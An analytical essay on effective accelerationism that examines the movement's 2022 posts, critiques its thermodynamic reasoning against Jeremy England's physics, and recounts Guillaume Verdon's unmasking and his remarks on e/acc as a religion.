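# Effective accelerationism's "thermodynamic god" and whether e/acc is a religion

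## What effective accelerationism is and what its 2022 posts argue

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose members think technological growth is good and want to speed it up, especially in artificial intelligence. It began on Twitter and the newsletter platform Substack in the spring of 2022. Four people writing under pseudonyms (Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) published the first newsletter that May, and Jezos announced the idea on Twitter the same month. In *Tech Strikes Back*, a friendly account of the movement in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova reports that Jezos admits the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", or deliberately unserious post. By 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. That December, Forbes revealed that Jezos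 was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that advanced AI could kill everyone, and want governments to slow its development or supervise it. People in e/acc call them "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. The two camps also disagree about charity. Mother Jones quotes a tweet in which Jezos calls charity a waste because charities don't sustain themselves and grow as corporations do, and recommends investing in startups instead.

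The British philosopher Nick Land and colleagues at Warwick University developed the original accelerationism in the 1990s, at a research group known as the Ccru. The newsletter Ecstatic Integration describes it as a weird, quasi-occult theory that called for technology and capital to speed up past the human. Land treated markets and machines as one self-improving system, technocapital, and expected it to end badly for humanity. E/acc adopts the idea of technocapital without his pessimism. Some who know the older tradition reject this version. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as market optimism relabelled for the age of AI, and Vincent Lê, in *The no-human future* (2026), distinguishes Land's much darker vision from the use that tech enthusiasts make of it. Land himself, however, has spoken in favour of e/acc.

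### Entropy, free energy and the Kardashev scale

The early e/acc posts rely on a few terms from physics. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what one can observe of a system. If a box holds 100 gas molecules and one notes only which half each is in, exactly one arrangement puts them all on the left, while about 10^29 split them evenly. A gas that starts on the left spreads out because almost all the arrangements open to it are spread-out ones. More generally, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, on average, which is the second law of thermodynamics.

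Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Gas confined to one side of a box can push a piston, but once it has spread throughout the box it no longer can, even though the box has lost no energy.

Living things stay highly ordered without breaking the second law of thermodynamics because they are not isolated systems. They take in free energy as food or sunlight and give off heat, and the entropy of their surroundings rises by at least as much as their own falls. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's December 2023 *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon compares life to a fire that seeks out free energy to grow, and points out that a person produces far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

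The Kardashev scale comes from astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted hypothetical civilizations by the power they command: a planet's worth (Type I), a star's (Type II) or a galaxy's (Type III). The personal essay *How to Get to Tomorrow* works through the later formula by Carl Sagan that fills in the gaps,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Type I is then 10^16 watts, and each further type takes ten billion times more. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives K ≈ 0.73. That sounds like most of the way to 1, but the scale is logarithmic and the real gap is a factor of 500. Verdon defines Type I more strictly, as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and on that definition the gap is nearer 9,000. Climbing this scale is the nearest thing e/acc has to a target. A University of Copenhagen glossary objects to the habit of equating more energy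 with more advancement, since those who do so have rarely asked whom the growth serves and at what cost.

### The chain of steps in the July 2022 post

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on 10 July, is the fullest early statement of the movement's reasoning. Jezos and bayeslord describe it as quickly assembled notes, so it would be unfair to read it as a treatise. They also send readers to "the original post by Swarthy", on a Substack newsletter of that name, and to other posts by bayeslord. But the *Notes* contain the movement's physics, which is supposed to support its other claims.

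Jezos and bayeslord write that life emerged by a process the physicist Jeremy England calls dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its environment. From this they conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. The rest of their argument depends on this claim, which they support by citing England and a theorem, without an equation or a derivation. Whether England's work supports so strong a claim is a question about physics, but the later steps have problems even if it does.

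The posts give an argument for why replication should be expected. If futures with more dissipation are more likely, and two organisms dissipate more than one, then futures full of things that copy themselves are also more likely. Evolution would then be a special case of the thermodynamic rule. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the initial claim about dissipation. The posts then explain intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation, since a creature that can spot useful patterns finds resources within its own lifetime, while evolution would need many generations. This explanation is also sensible, but it doesn't depend on entropy.

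In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord assert without argument that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale, in "a simple phase transition", the physicist's term for an abrupt change like water freezing. Towards the end, they rely on this claim when they tell worried readers that there is no need to fear unconscious "zombie" superintelligences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. But if awareness uses energy and adds nothing to performance, selection would favour the zombies, and nothing in the post rules that out.

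Jezos and bayeslord next discuss companies, states and other groups, which they call "meta-organisms". In their account, these compete for resources, which under capitalism typically flow to those that are useful to civilization as a whole. This is another assertion, and it has important exceptions even with the qualifier "typically". An oil company that leaves others to deal with its pollution can attract plenty of capital while making civilization worse off. The two conclude that capitalism is "hence a form of intelligence". This inference relies on an analogy with the brain, which notices opportunities and directs effort towards them. A market does something similar with prices and investment. A footnote credits Land with the same view.

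The best-argued stretch of the post is the case against central control. It opens with a citation, to Ronald Fisher's theorem in population genetics, for the idea that a varied population adapts faster. The arguments that follow are about information:

- Regulators see only part of a society, and what they do see degrades as it passes up a hierarchy.
- Societies are chaotic systems, so small errors in a planner's model grow into large ones.
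- Whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy has corrupted the whole of it.

These are serious arguments, and economists have long made similar ones without appealing to thermodynamics. They support the view that a free, varied system will reach a goal more reliably than a planned one, but they don't establish what the goal should be. They also don't count against every rule. Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and liability is a legal rule that somebody has to write and enforce.

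The "technocapital singularity" is at the top of the chain, and Jezos and bayeslord describe it as the limit that the whole process of adaptation approaches. They do not argue that such a limit exists or describe what living near it would be like. Verdon later told Fridman that he doubts there will be a singularity at any finite date and expects one long exponential instead.

### From description to prescription

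Roughly a third of the way down the list, just after the line about capitalism, Jezos and bayeslord give e/acc its first goal, which is to acknowledge this adaptive principle and help it accelerate. The post moves here from claims about how the world works to a recommendation, and its vocabulary soon changes too. E/acc is about "having faith" in the process of adaptation. It aims to follow the "will of the universe", which Jezos and bayeslord explain as leaning into a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilizations.

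A bias in probabilities is not a will, and the *Notes* puts "will of the universe" in quotation marks, which suggests that the two writers know this. The argument depends more on a smaller change of wording. At the start of the *Notes*, the favoured futures are those in which matter turns free energy into *entropy*. By the time the "will of the universe" appears, civilizations are turning free energy into *utility*. A wildfire turns free energy into entropy very effectively, but almost no one finds it useful. "Utility" means what someone wants or values, and no step in the argument connects entropy to that.

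The same part of the post says that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter whether future minds run on living bodies. Most of the free energy in the universe lies far from Earth, and the post argues that consciousness will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. The *Notes* do not promise that the growth they call for will be for people. Jezos and bayeslord present their position as a contrast with transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology. Émile Torres, a critic of both movements, replies in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (2023) that most transhumanists have no allegiance to the biological substrate either.

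Another Substack post, "What the F* is e/acc", is much tamer. Fridman read its four goals aloud to Verdon:

1. Increase the energy that humanity can harness, which in the short term almost certainly means nuclear fission.
2. Increase human flourishing through policies that favour population growth and economic growth.
3. Create artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.
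4. Develop transport between planets and between stars.

Many people could agree with most of that list without having a view on the origin of life. The list also includes human flourishing, which fits awkwardly with the indifference to biology.

So what takes anyone from the physics to the goals? Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that premises purely about what *is* the case do not entail a conclusion about what *ought* to be. Torres brings this charge against Verdon directly, and calls the mistake one that any undergraduate in philosophy would spot. Written out, the argument has a hole in the middle:

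- The universe makes futures with more growth likelier.
- (Missing: people ought to promote whatever the universe makes likelier.)
- So people ought to promote growth.

In the comments under the *Notes*, one reader tested the missing line with a hypothetical case in which your mother has cancer. Her doctor could treat it, but says the universe wills her death so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He then spends the rest of the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralization. Even if his science is perfect, it gives her no reason to go untreated, and more science of the same kind would not supply one.

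Another commenter defended e/acc, writing that life, which captures free energy to preserve itself, is worth expanding, and that nobody is proposing to let things happen because nature wills them. This answers the doctor, but by replacing the missing premise with a different one, "the growth of life is good", which a person may accept or reject regardless of the second law of thermodynamics. Verdon made much the same argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said the core thesis is that adaptation got us here, and "that process is good and we should keep it going".

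He gives several reasons for thinking this process is good, some stronger than others. One is that we have a responsibility to extend the process because it brought us here. But the same process also produced smallpox, which people were right to eradicate. Another is that energy is a better measure than pleasure because it is objective and hard to game. Energy is easy to measure, but a country could raise its score by running electric heaters in a desert, and being measurable doesn't make something worth maximizing. His strongest reason is that if we cherish life and consciousness, we have to spread them to preserve them, because the choice is to "grow or die". This argument does have a proper value premise, but its factual premise is weak, because there are many possible futures between perpetual growth and death, including slower growth, or growth in some technologies and restraint in others.

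### The gravity reply

Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing human civilization to an equation and then optimizing it. Verdon answered that the claim is only about the statistical distribution of future states and doesn't predetermine what anyone does. He compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people don't really have a choice about obeying, whether or not they believe in it. By this account, e/acc just describes what is there and plans accordingly.

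If growth were inevitable, it would not need a movement to promote it. Murphy (2020), in a textbook on energy, remarks that physics needs no police or courts because nature enforces its laws automatically. If growth were a law in that sense, neither accelerationists nor "decels", their rude name for people who want to slow it down, could affect it. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a manifesto from the movement in which the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Yet the manifesto's stated aim is to *maximize the probability* of the technocapital singularity, which makes sense only if the singularity might not happen.

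Verdon's answer to Fridman points to the other possibility, that growth is a tendency people can help along or hold back. He says as much elsewhere in the interview, where he calls pessimism about the future self-fulfilling and hopes that optimism will be too. This view is more believable, but it makes growth a choice. The comparison with gravity then no longer helps, because people work against gravity whenever they put up a building. An architect has to know how things fall to design a building that will stand, but that knowledge doesn't show that falling is good.

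The reply can be read more charitably as advice about survival. Whatever grows fastest will dominate the future, so anyone who wants to be part of it should join in. Verdon says something close to this when he describes the alternative as getting left behind and moving back into the forest. This reading avoids the is-ought problem because it applies only to people who already want to last. But it assumes that those who serve the process will survive it. Fridman put to him the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could end in human extinction. Verdon replied that customers select the AIs that are useful to them, much as people once turned wolves into dogs. That is a fair description of the market in 2023, but wolves were never cleverer than the people breeding them, and the dispute is about what happens when AIs are cleverer than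 people.

### Growth for ordinary reasons

A good part of e/acc does not depend on thermodynamics, and Asparouhova's account in The New Atlantis barely relies on it. The people she describes think that the technology industry has become timid and that a culture afraid of the future will produce nothing of value. They want their peers to build things for future generations. She places them near writers such as the economist Tyler Cowen, who have argued that technological and economic progress raised living standards over the past two centuries but has since slowed. These are ordinary reasons for wanting growth, and they can be checked against evidence. They also do not commit anyone to recklessness. Bayeslord has called work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) valuable "reliability engineering", and objected to tweets saying that e/acc opposes it.

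E/acc and its opponents both value growth. As Torres points out in Truthdig, the effective altruist William MacAskill also wants a very large civilization that settles space, and also fears stagnation. The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and whether governments or markets would handle that danger better. Torres quotes Verdon putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at "zero or near zero". That contradicts what Verdon told Fridman, which was that he has no such estimate because the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate one. Someone who wants civilization to be enormous in a thousand years has to form some view of the odds that AI ends it first, and a theory of how life arose from matter does not supply one.

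## What Jeremy England's physics shows and what it does not

The claim in the *Notes* that the universe "exponentially favors" energy-capturing futures rests on papers Jeremy England wrote as a physicist at MIT. Those papers support a narrower claim about matter that is continually driven by an outside source of energy. If two outcomes are alike in several other respects, the one whose formation released more heat is more likely, but those other respects matter a great deal. Searches found no public comment by England on e/acc, so this comparison relies on his papers.

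### A process and its reverse

England starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming a billiard ball as it rolls to a stop, then playing the film backwards. Newton's laws allow the backwards version. The atoms of the cloth would just have to jostle in exactly the right way to kick the ball into motion. Crooks's relation gives the odds:

(chance of a process) / (chance of its reverse) = e^(Q / kT)

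Here Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of a molecule's random thermal motion. The reverse process starts from the end state with every velocity flipped, and any outside force also runs backwards. A molecule that releases 10 kT of heat as it changes shape is about 22,000 times more likely to make that change than to reverse it. A 170-gram billiard ball moving at 2 metres per second releases about 8 × 10^19 kT at room temperature as it rolls to a stop, which is why nobody has seen a ball at rest start rolling by itself.

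This exponential is presumably where the "exponentially" in the *Notes* comes from. But Crooks's relation compares a process with its own reverse, and that does not settle which of two different processes will happen. Suppose a system can move to state A or state B in the next minute:

| Destination | Chance of going there | Chance of the reverse | Heat released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 13.8 kT |
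| B | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 2.3 kT |

Both rows obey the relation exactly. Going to A releases six times as much heat, and yet B is 50 times likelier.

### What a copy costs

In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), England applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. A bacterium divides far more often than two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and its food, so division has to release heat. England derived a minimum for that heat, which rises with the speed of copying and the durability of the copies.

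In the 2012 preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England calculated that an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. The copying reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts some 30 million years, so the same reaction at the same speed would have to release 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than it can supply. England took this as a hint about why early life might have used RNA.

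A result like this sets a minimum on the heat a replicator must release. It doesn't follow that matter tends to become replicators, or that a replicator does better by releasing more heat.

Physicists have disagreed about how far even the minimum holds. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's relation by another route and judged the physical ideas behind it serious. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general framework but rejects its application to replicators. England assumed that replicators multiply at a fixed rate each, and also decay at a fixed rate each into exactly the ingredients they came from. Kolchinsky extends the bound to a population of n replicators and gets

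entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(growth rate / decay rate) + ln n

Because the population can be arbitrarily large, a single copy would have to produce infinite entropy, so at least one of the assumptions must be dropped. A replicator can instead decay into different waste products, but then growth and decay are separate processes, and no general law relates their rates to dissipation. RNA breaking up in water seems to be an example, since it does not turn back into the energy-rich building blocks it came from. If so, the RNA and DNA figures no longer have a basis.

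### Comparing two outcomes

*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016), the later paper that the *Notes* rely on, directly compares the likelihood of two outcomes. Its system is a collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, meaning surroundings at a steady temperature that can absorb any amount of heat. An outside force that varies over time, called the drive, does work on the particles.

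The outcomes are macrostates. A macrostate is a description of a system by its observable features, such as "1,000 bacteria in the dish", which a vast number of microscopic arrangements would fit. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = −ΔD + ln [R(A) / R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P is the chance of ending up in each outcome, and Δ means A's value minus B's. The terms on the right work as follows:

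- D measures how far the particles within an outcome are from thermal equilibrium, the settled state they would reach if nothing disturbed them. Being closer to equilibrium makes an outcome likelier.
- R is the chance of getting back from an outcome to the start by a typical route run in reverse. An easier return makes an outcome *likelier*. This sounds backwards, but a low barrier between two states helps traffic in both directions.
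- Ψ is the average dissipated work, in units of kT. It is the work the drive does on the system, minus any free energy the system gains and keeps. More of it makes an outcome likelier, and this is the term behind dissipative adaptation.
- Φ corrects for variation between routes. For the same average, outcomes that dissipate reliably are likelier than outcomes that dissipate erratically.

So the *Notes* have a real basis. If the other three terms are equal, the odds do grow exponentially with dissipated work. But those terms are rarely equal. In the table above, dissipation favours A by 11.5 and ease of return favours B by 15.4. B therefore leads by 3.9, which makes it about 50 times as likely (e^3.9 ≈ 50). Such cases are not unusual, because by Crooks's relation a route that releases more heat has a reverse that is rarer *relative to* the route itself, so R can offset a gain in Ψ.

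Internal energy can also cancel the effect of the drive. If the drive does 10 kT more work on the way to A, but A stores 12 kT more free energy, then A has the lower dissipated work. Conversely, a system can dissipate a lot of energy without any drive by running down its own stores, as a dead log does when it rots. e/acc's argument needs systems that are good at capturing energy, and high dissipation doesn't show that they are.

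Perunov and colleagues illustrate the formula with a particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. The drive raises and lowers the left barrier and the energy of the left-hand state together, so that hopping back is always equally hard from either side. The particle then goes left more often, and hops to the left typically release heat while hops to the right release none. With barriers of 10 kT, a left hop is about 150 times as likely as a right hop at the best moment of the cycle. But they contrived the drive to make the return chances equal, and they write that the idea of matter flowing towards more dissipation is "too simple to be true in general".

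Their other example has two self-replicators, with growth rates of 2 and 1. Among outcomes that are about equally hard to reverse, those dominated by the faster type are the most likely and have also produced the most entropy. This is the closest the paper comes to the claim in the *Notes* that evolution is a special case of a thermodynamic rule. The result is modest because the model starts with replicators and their growth rates already in place, and Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that the winner is obvious. They wanted a description that might also work where the winner is less obvious.

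That would require knowing R, which they acknowledge is difficult. Calculating R exactly requires complete knowledge of every transition the system can make, and with that knowledge one might as well simulate the whole system.

### The wine glass

Dissipative adaptation is a hypothesis built on this formula. An external drive can push matter over an energy barrier that it would rarely cross through random jostling. If the energy then leaves as heat, it can't push the matter back. These changes therefore tend to last, and as they accumulate, the matter comes to look adapted to the drive.

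The claim became stronger in popular accounts. According to a January 2014 summary, which Pythagorean shared in the forum post *A "new" thermodynamic theory of life*, groups of atoms often restructure themselves to dissipate more and more energy. England rejected the general version of this claim in 2015. He wrote that dissipation need not keep rising, and that having absorbed energy in the past does not guarantee that a system can keep absorbing it. Close to equilibrium, he added, a system can even settle into the steady state that produces the least entropy. He also described the idea that complicated matter has a huge variety of equally easy-to-reach outcomes as a speculative hypothesis that needs to be tested system by system.

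If a singer hits the right note, a wine glass vibrates strongly, absorbs a lot of energy and shatters, and the shards no longer respond to the note. Perunov and colleagues point out that the shards' form reflects a history of absorbing work, even though they are now worse at absorbing it. The theory covers the shards as well as it covers a growing colony of bacteria. A civilization that burned through its resources and collapsed would also have dissipated a lot of energy.

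Simulations show the effect in some systems. In *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated randomly connected chemical networks in which only rare combinations of concentrations could tap a strong outside force. Over long times, the networks drifted towards states finely tuned to extremes of that force. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, simulated particles reacted with one another under a rhythmic force and settled into structures that resonated with it. The extra work these structures absorbed helped stabilize them. Perunov and colleagues also mention a laboratory experiment in which silver nanorods assembled under coloured light and came to match its frequency.

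These are good reasons to take seriously the idea that driven matter sometimes undergoes dissipative adaptation. But none of the systems was alive, and a toy chemistry that tunes itself to a force is very weak evidence for a law about civilizations.

### A tree, Mercury and the universe

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical post on the web forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in England's derivation but questions how much it can predict. The first problem is that the formula applies only to a system with a heat bath and an outside drive. A shaken dish of bacteria qualifies, and so does the Earth, which takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space. The formula does not apply to the universe as a whole because, as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. England's theory therefore does not support claims about what "the universe exponentially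 favors".

A defender could limit the claim to the parts of the universe that have a drive, which include most of the places anyone cares about. The critic's next two cases are about these parts.

Dark soil in sunlight turns the light directly into heat. If a tree grows there, it turns some of the light into sugar and later burns the sugar, so nearly all of the light still becomes heat. Total dissipation is about the same either way, so according to the critic, it can't explain why there is a tree.

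One reader objected that a tree is the better dissipator, and that a good seed in good soil is overwhelmingly likely to grow. The critic replied that the comparison depends on details such as the colour of the soil, and that a black solar panel wired to a heater might dissipate more than either. Another reader suggested drawing the boundary around a box of air 100 metres up, where light would otherwise pass through, so that anything able to catch it there would add dissipation.

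The first reader has a point about heat. Trees cool themselves by evaporating water, and the same energy carries more entropy when it leaves at a lower temperature. But the gain is small, under 2 percent for a canopy at 295 kelvin instead of 300. The reader is surely also right about the seed, though everyone knows that from experience with seeds, not from calculating R. The box of air shows that one can find *some* boundary within which a structure adds dissipation, but a theory does not predict much if the boundary has to be chosen afterwards.

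Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, and its radius is 0.38 of the Earth's, so in total it receives between about two-thirds and one and a half times as much. It therefore dissipates roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, but it has no life. Mercury has no oceans and its chemistry offers no easy route to life, so chemistry explains the difference between the two planets.

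### Two black holes against a galactic civilization

Set England's theory aside for a moment and judge futures simply by how much entropy they produce. How much would an enormous civilization contribute?

Suppose a civilization used the whole output of a galaxy, about 10^37 watts, which is slightly above Type III on the Kardashev scale, and released it all as heat at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space. Dividing power by temperature shows that it would produce 3.7 × 10^36 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, or about 1.2 × 10^44 joules per kelvin a year.

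Now let two black holes merge, each with 3 times the mass of the Sun. A black hole's entropy is

S = 4πGkM² / ħc

where M is its mass and the other symbols are constants of nature. One solar mass gives 1.45 × 10^54 joules per kelvin. Entropy goes up with the *square* of the mass, so each black hole has 9 times that amount, which makes 18 for the pair. A merged hole of 6 solar masses has 36. The merger therefore adds 18 × 1.45 × 10^54, or 2.6 × 10^55, joules per kelvin.

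**That is about 220 billion years of the civilization's output**, or 16 times the present age of the universe. Real mergers lose some mass as gravitational waves and leave a spinning hole, which cuts the gain to a little over half, but this hardly changes the picture. (The LessWrong critic, who came up with the comparison while answering a reader, put the figure at over 3 trillion years, which is more than ten times too high.)

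In the critic's example, the merger would threaten an inhabited star system, and the civilization steers one of the black holes away to save it. This prevents more entropy than the civilization will ever produce, so anyone who ranked futures by entropy would have to call the rescue a disaster.

E/acc could answer that it only wants the entropy that comes from life and intelligence putting energy to use. That is reasonable, but then entropy is no longer the measure, and someone has to decide which uses count. The critic grants that life might be the best available way to produce entropy on a single planet, because turning the Earth into a black hole is so hard. But the *Notes* extend the argument to the whole cosmos, where life produces a negligible share of the entropy.

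### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The *Notes* cite Fisher's theorem in their case against central control. The theorem holds that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society has to maintain variance.

A simple test case has two replicators that start in equal numbers, one leaving 2 copies per generation and the other leaving 1.

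| Generation | Share of the faster type | Average fitness | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 67% | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.80 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 89% | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.001 |

The theorem holds in each generation, with average fitness rising by the variance divided by the current average, starting with 0.25 / 1.5 ≈ 0.17. But the last column falls almost to zero, because selection uses up variance as it raises fitness. Maintaining variety therefore requires something besides competition, such as mutation or, in a market, new firms and perhaps a competition authority that stops the winner from buying all its rivals. As long as conditions stay the same, though, keeping the slower type only lowers average fitness.

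Conditions do change, though, which supports Verdon's argument. Suppose the two types swap fitness after generation 10. Average fitness drops to about 1, but the rare type now doubles each generation, and ten generations later it makes up half the population again. The population recovers because it kept variety that had seemed useless for ten generations. If the rare type had died out, average fitness would have stayed at 1 for good.

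Biologists have studied this in much richer models. *Stochastic and information-thermodynamic structures of population dynamics in a fluctuating environment* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2017) describes living things as having moved gradually from random diversification towards sensing their surroundings and making decisions. Random diversification supports the *Notes*, but the move towards sensing and deciding fits them less well, since gathering information and acting on it is roughly what a planner tries to do.

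Better evidence for e/acc comes from ecology. *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (Goyal et al., 2023) models communities in which every species takes as much energy as it can for itself. Sufficiently diverse communities almost always sustained themselves, and they extracted close to the maximum possible energy, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. This result is much closer to the claims about competition in the *Notes* than anything in England's papers, although it comes from a conceptual model of nutrient cycles, not of an economy.

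In the two-replicator case, a type that does badly harms only itself. If the slower type instead had a small chance, each generation, of killing everything in the dish, the population might do better without it, even in a changing environment. How much better would depend on the size of that chance. Fisher's theorem has no term for variants of this kind, and people who want to regulate AI think that some of the available AI variants are like this.

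## Verdon's unmasking and Verdon's own words on religion, 2023 to 2026

On 1 December 2023, Forbes published *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* and identified Guillaume Verdon as the person behind the account. It did so mainly by comparing his voice in talks he had given under his own name with Jezos's voice in Twitter's live audio rooms. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the reporters had also searched filings with the US securities regulator and looked at his private Facebook account. They then contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. This frightened him, because investors are the closest thing a startup founder has to a boss.

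Forbes told Verdon that his identity was a matter of public interest. He took the reason to be that Jezos had just passed 50,000 followers, and asked where the line was. His main objection was that anonymous accounts keep powerful people in check, and that the AI companies Jezos criticized would now know whom to pressure. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his job or his record. An episode about the naming, listed on Mofibo, includes a segment on whether journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous.

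Verdon told Fridman that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their decisions. That is a much better reason to name him than his follower count, which is a weak reason to name anyone. He was also starting an AI hardware company while campaigning under another name against heavy regulation of AI, so readers of that campaign had some claim to know about the company. The silencing he feared doesn't seem to have happened. The New Atlantis reproduces a photo he posted under his real name the day after the article, and in 2026 he was still giving interviews as Beff Jezos.

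The article forced Verdon to reveal his company, Extropic, earlier than he had planned. In December 2023 he disclosed roughly what it did, and the company announced a seed round (a startup's first substantial investment) of $14.1 million. Quantum computers need expensive protection from random noise, whereas Extropic wants to build chips that use the random motion of matter, so that the physics of the chip itself does the calculations for generative AI. Verdon calls such a machine a thermodynamic computer. He founded the company at about the same time as he wrote the 2022 notes, so both his business and his philosophy drew on thermodynamics.

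### "Thermodynamics being our god"

As Jezos, Verdon has called e/acc "a meta-religion" and "a form of spirituality" on Twitter, and has also written that it is "not a cult". He explained his views at more length in the Fridman interview, which Fortune (2023) dates to Friday 29 December.

Almost two hours in, Verdon said, without joking, that there had been a "vacuum of spirituality and culture", that people no longer felt they belonged to any group, and that "parasitic ideologies" had filled the gap. He proposed a very thin shared framework within which many subcultures would compete for followers, and he denied wanting to tell anyone how to live.

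Fridman then asked whether e/acc was to some degree a cult. Verdon asked him to define the word, and Fridman said he was worried about groupthink, with everyone chanting "e/acc" like the sheep in *Animal Farm*. Verdon began by saying that it was fun. He described meta-irony, speaking so that the audience can't tell whether you are serious, and gave the example "we talk about thermodynamics being our god". He added that they sometimes did cult-like things but had no ceremonies or robes. Fridman said, "Not yet," and Verdon agreed, "Not yet, no."

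His serious answer was that cults usually stop members from defecting or starting a rival version, whereas e/acc encourages both. It has no formal organization, and anyone who dislikes part of it can "fork" it, as programmers do when they copy a project and change it their own way. He mentioned the fork d/acc, in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, looks for a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety.

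This is a good reply to the charge that e/acc is a cult, but a weaker one to the charge that it is a religion, since Protestants have been splitting into new denominations for five hundred years. The freedom to fork is also limited, because forks can differ over how to keep adaptation going but not over the core thesis that adaptation is good. Someone who rejected that thesis could leave without trouble, but it would be odd to call their new position a version of e/acc.

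Fridman later asked Verdon for the "why" of the whole machine. Verdon answered, "The why is thermodynamics", because it had led to life, civilization and technology. He then asked why thermodynamics exists, went through some ideas about many possible universes, and said he didn't know. He hoped that a civilization far beyond Type III on the Kardashev scale might engineer black holes that pass information into new universes, leaving a legacy after this universe has run down. He called the idea poetic and "purely conjecture".

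### The religion question and the "conduit"

*Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, a 9 February 2024 episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, has a chapter of about six minutes called "Why We're Here & The e/acc Religion?". The podcast, not Verdon, chose that title. The next chapters cover thermodynamics and life, human happiness, and the objection that cancer also grows.

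The investor Joe Lonsdale promised listeners of *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* a discussion of how e/acc is "compatible with religion". These are again the host's words, but they fit what Verdon told Fridman about a thin framework. If supporting growth is all e/acc requires, a Catholic can join without giving up any beliefs. "Meta-religion" may mean this kind of layer above people's existing faiths, which doesn't replace them. But a Catholic who believes that God made human beings for a purpose can't easily accept the stronger versions of e/acc, in which the "why" of their existence is thermodynamics.

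Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), published on 19 December, opens with a slogan from Jezos that uses the stronger version. He tells unnamed people who claim to be building "an artificial god in the human image" that his side is building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". He ends with "We are not the same", a line from an internet meme in which someone boasts of having a better reason for doing what everyone else does.

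The slogan is partly a joke and partly an advertisement. The god in the human image is presumably artificial general intelligence, a term Verdon had told Fridman he disliked because it treats human intelligence as the standard. The "conduit" can mean technological civilization, but it also fits Extropic, which was building computers that run on thermodynamics while its competitors built models that imitate human writing. The slogan doesn't explain what the thermodynamic god is, beyond the claim that it created us.

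### The exchange with roon

In July 2026, Verdon defined "thermo god" as the generative process behind life and intelligence, in an exchange on X (formerly Twitter) with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. He also denied that there would ever be one "machine god". Roon answered that a single replicator could end up taking nearly everything, and Verdon replied that diversity is more robust.

On 31 May 2022, in a tweet preserved by Know Your Meme, Jezos wrote of "a fractal optimization algorithm that created life, intelligence", and of e/acc's aim to expand it. The tweet had three likes. The god Verdon described in 2024 appears to be the same algorithm under a grander name, so the definition was not a retreat under pressure.

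Verdon and roon were partly addressing different questions when they discussed the separate issue of whether there will be one machine god. Roon's point was about who wins. If two replicators start out equal in number and one grows 1 percent faster per generation, the faster one will make up 99.9 percent of the total after about 700 generations, provided that conditions don't change and the slower one has nowhere to escape the competition.

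Verdon's point was about what lasts. If a shock has a 1 in 10 chance of destroying any given AI system, a world with only one system has a 1 in 10 chance of losing everything. With ten systems that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is 1 in 10 billion. That figure depends on independence, and AI systems built in similar ways from similar data may well share weaknesses. Even if diversity is far more robust, it won't necessarily win, because a fragile monopoly can take over long before a shock destroys it.

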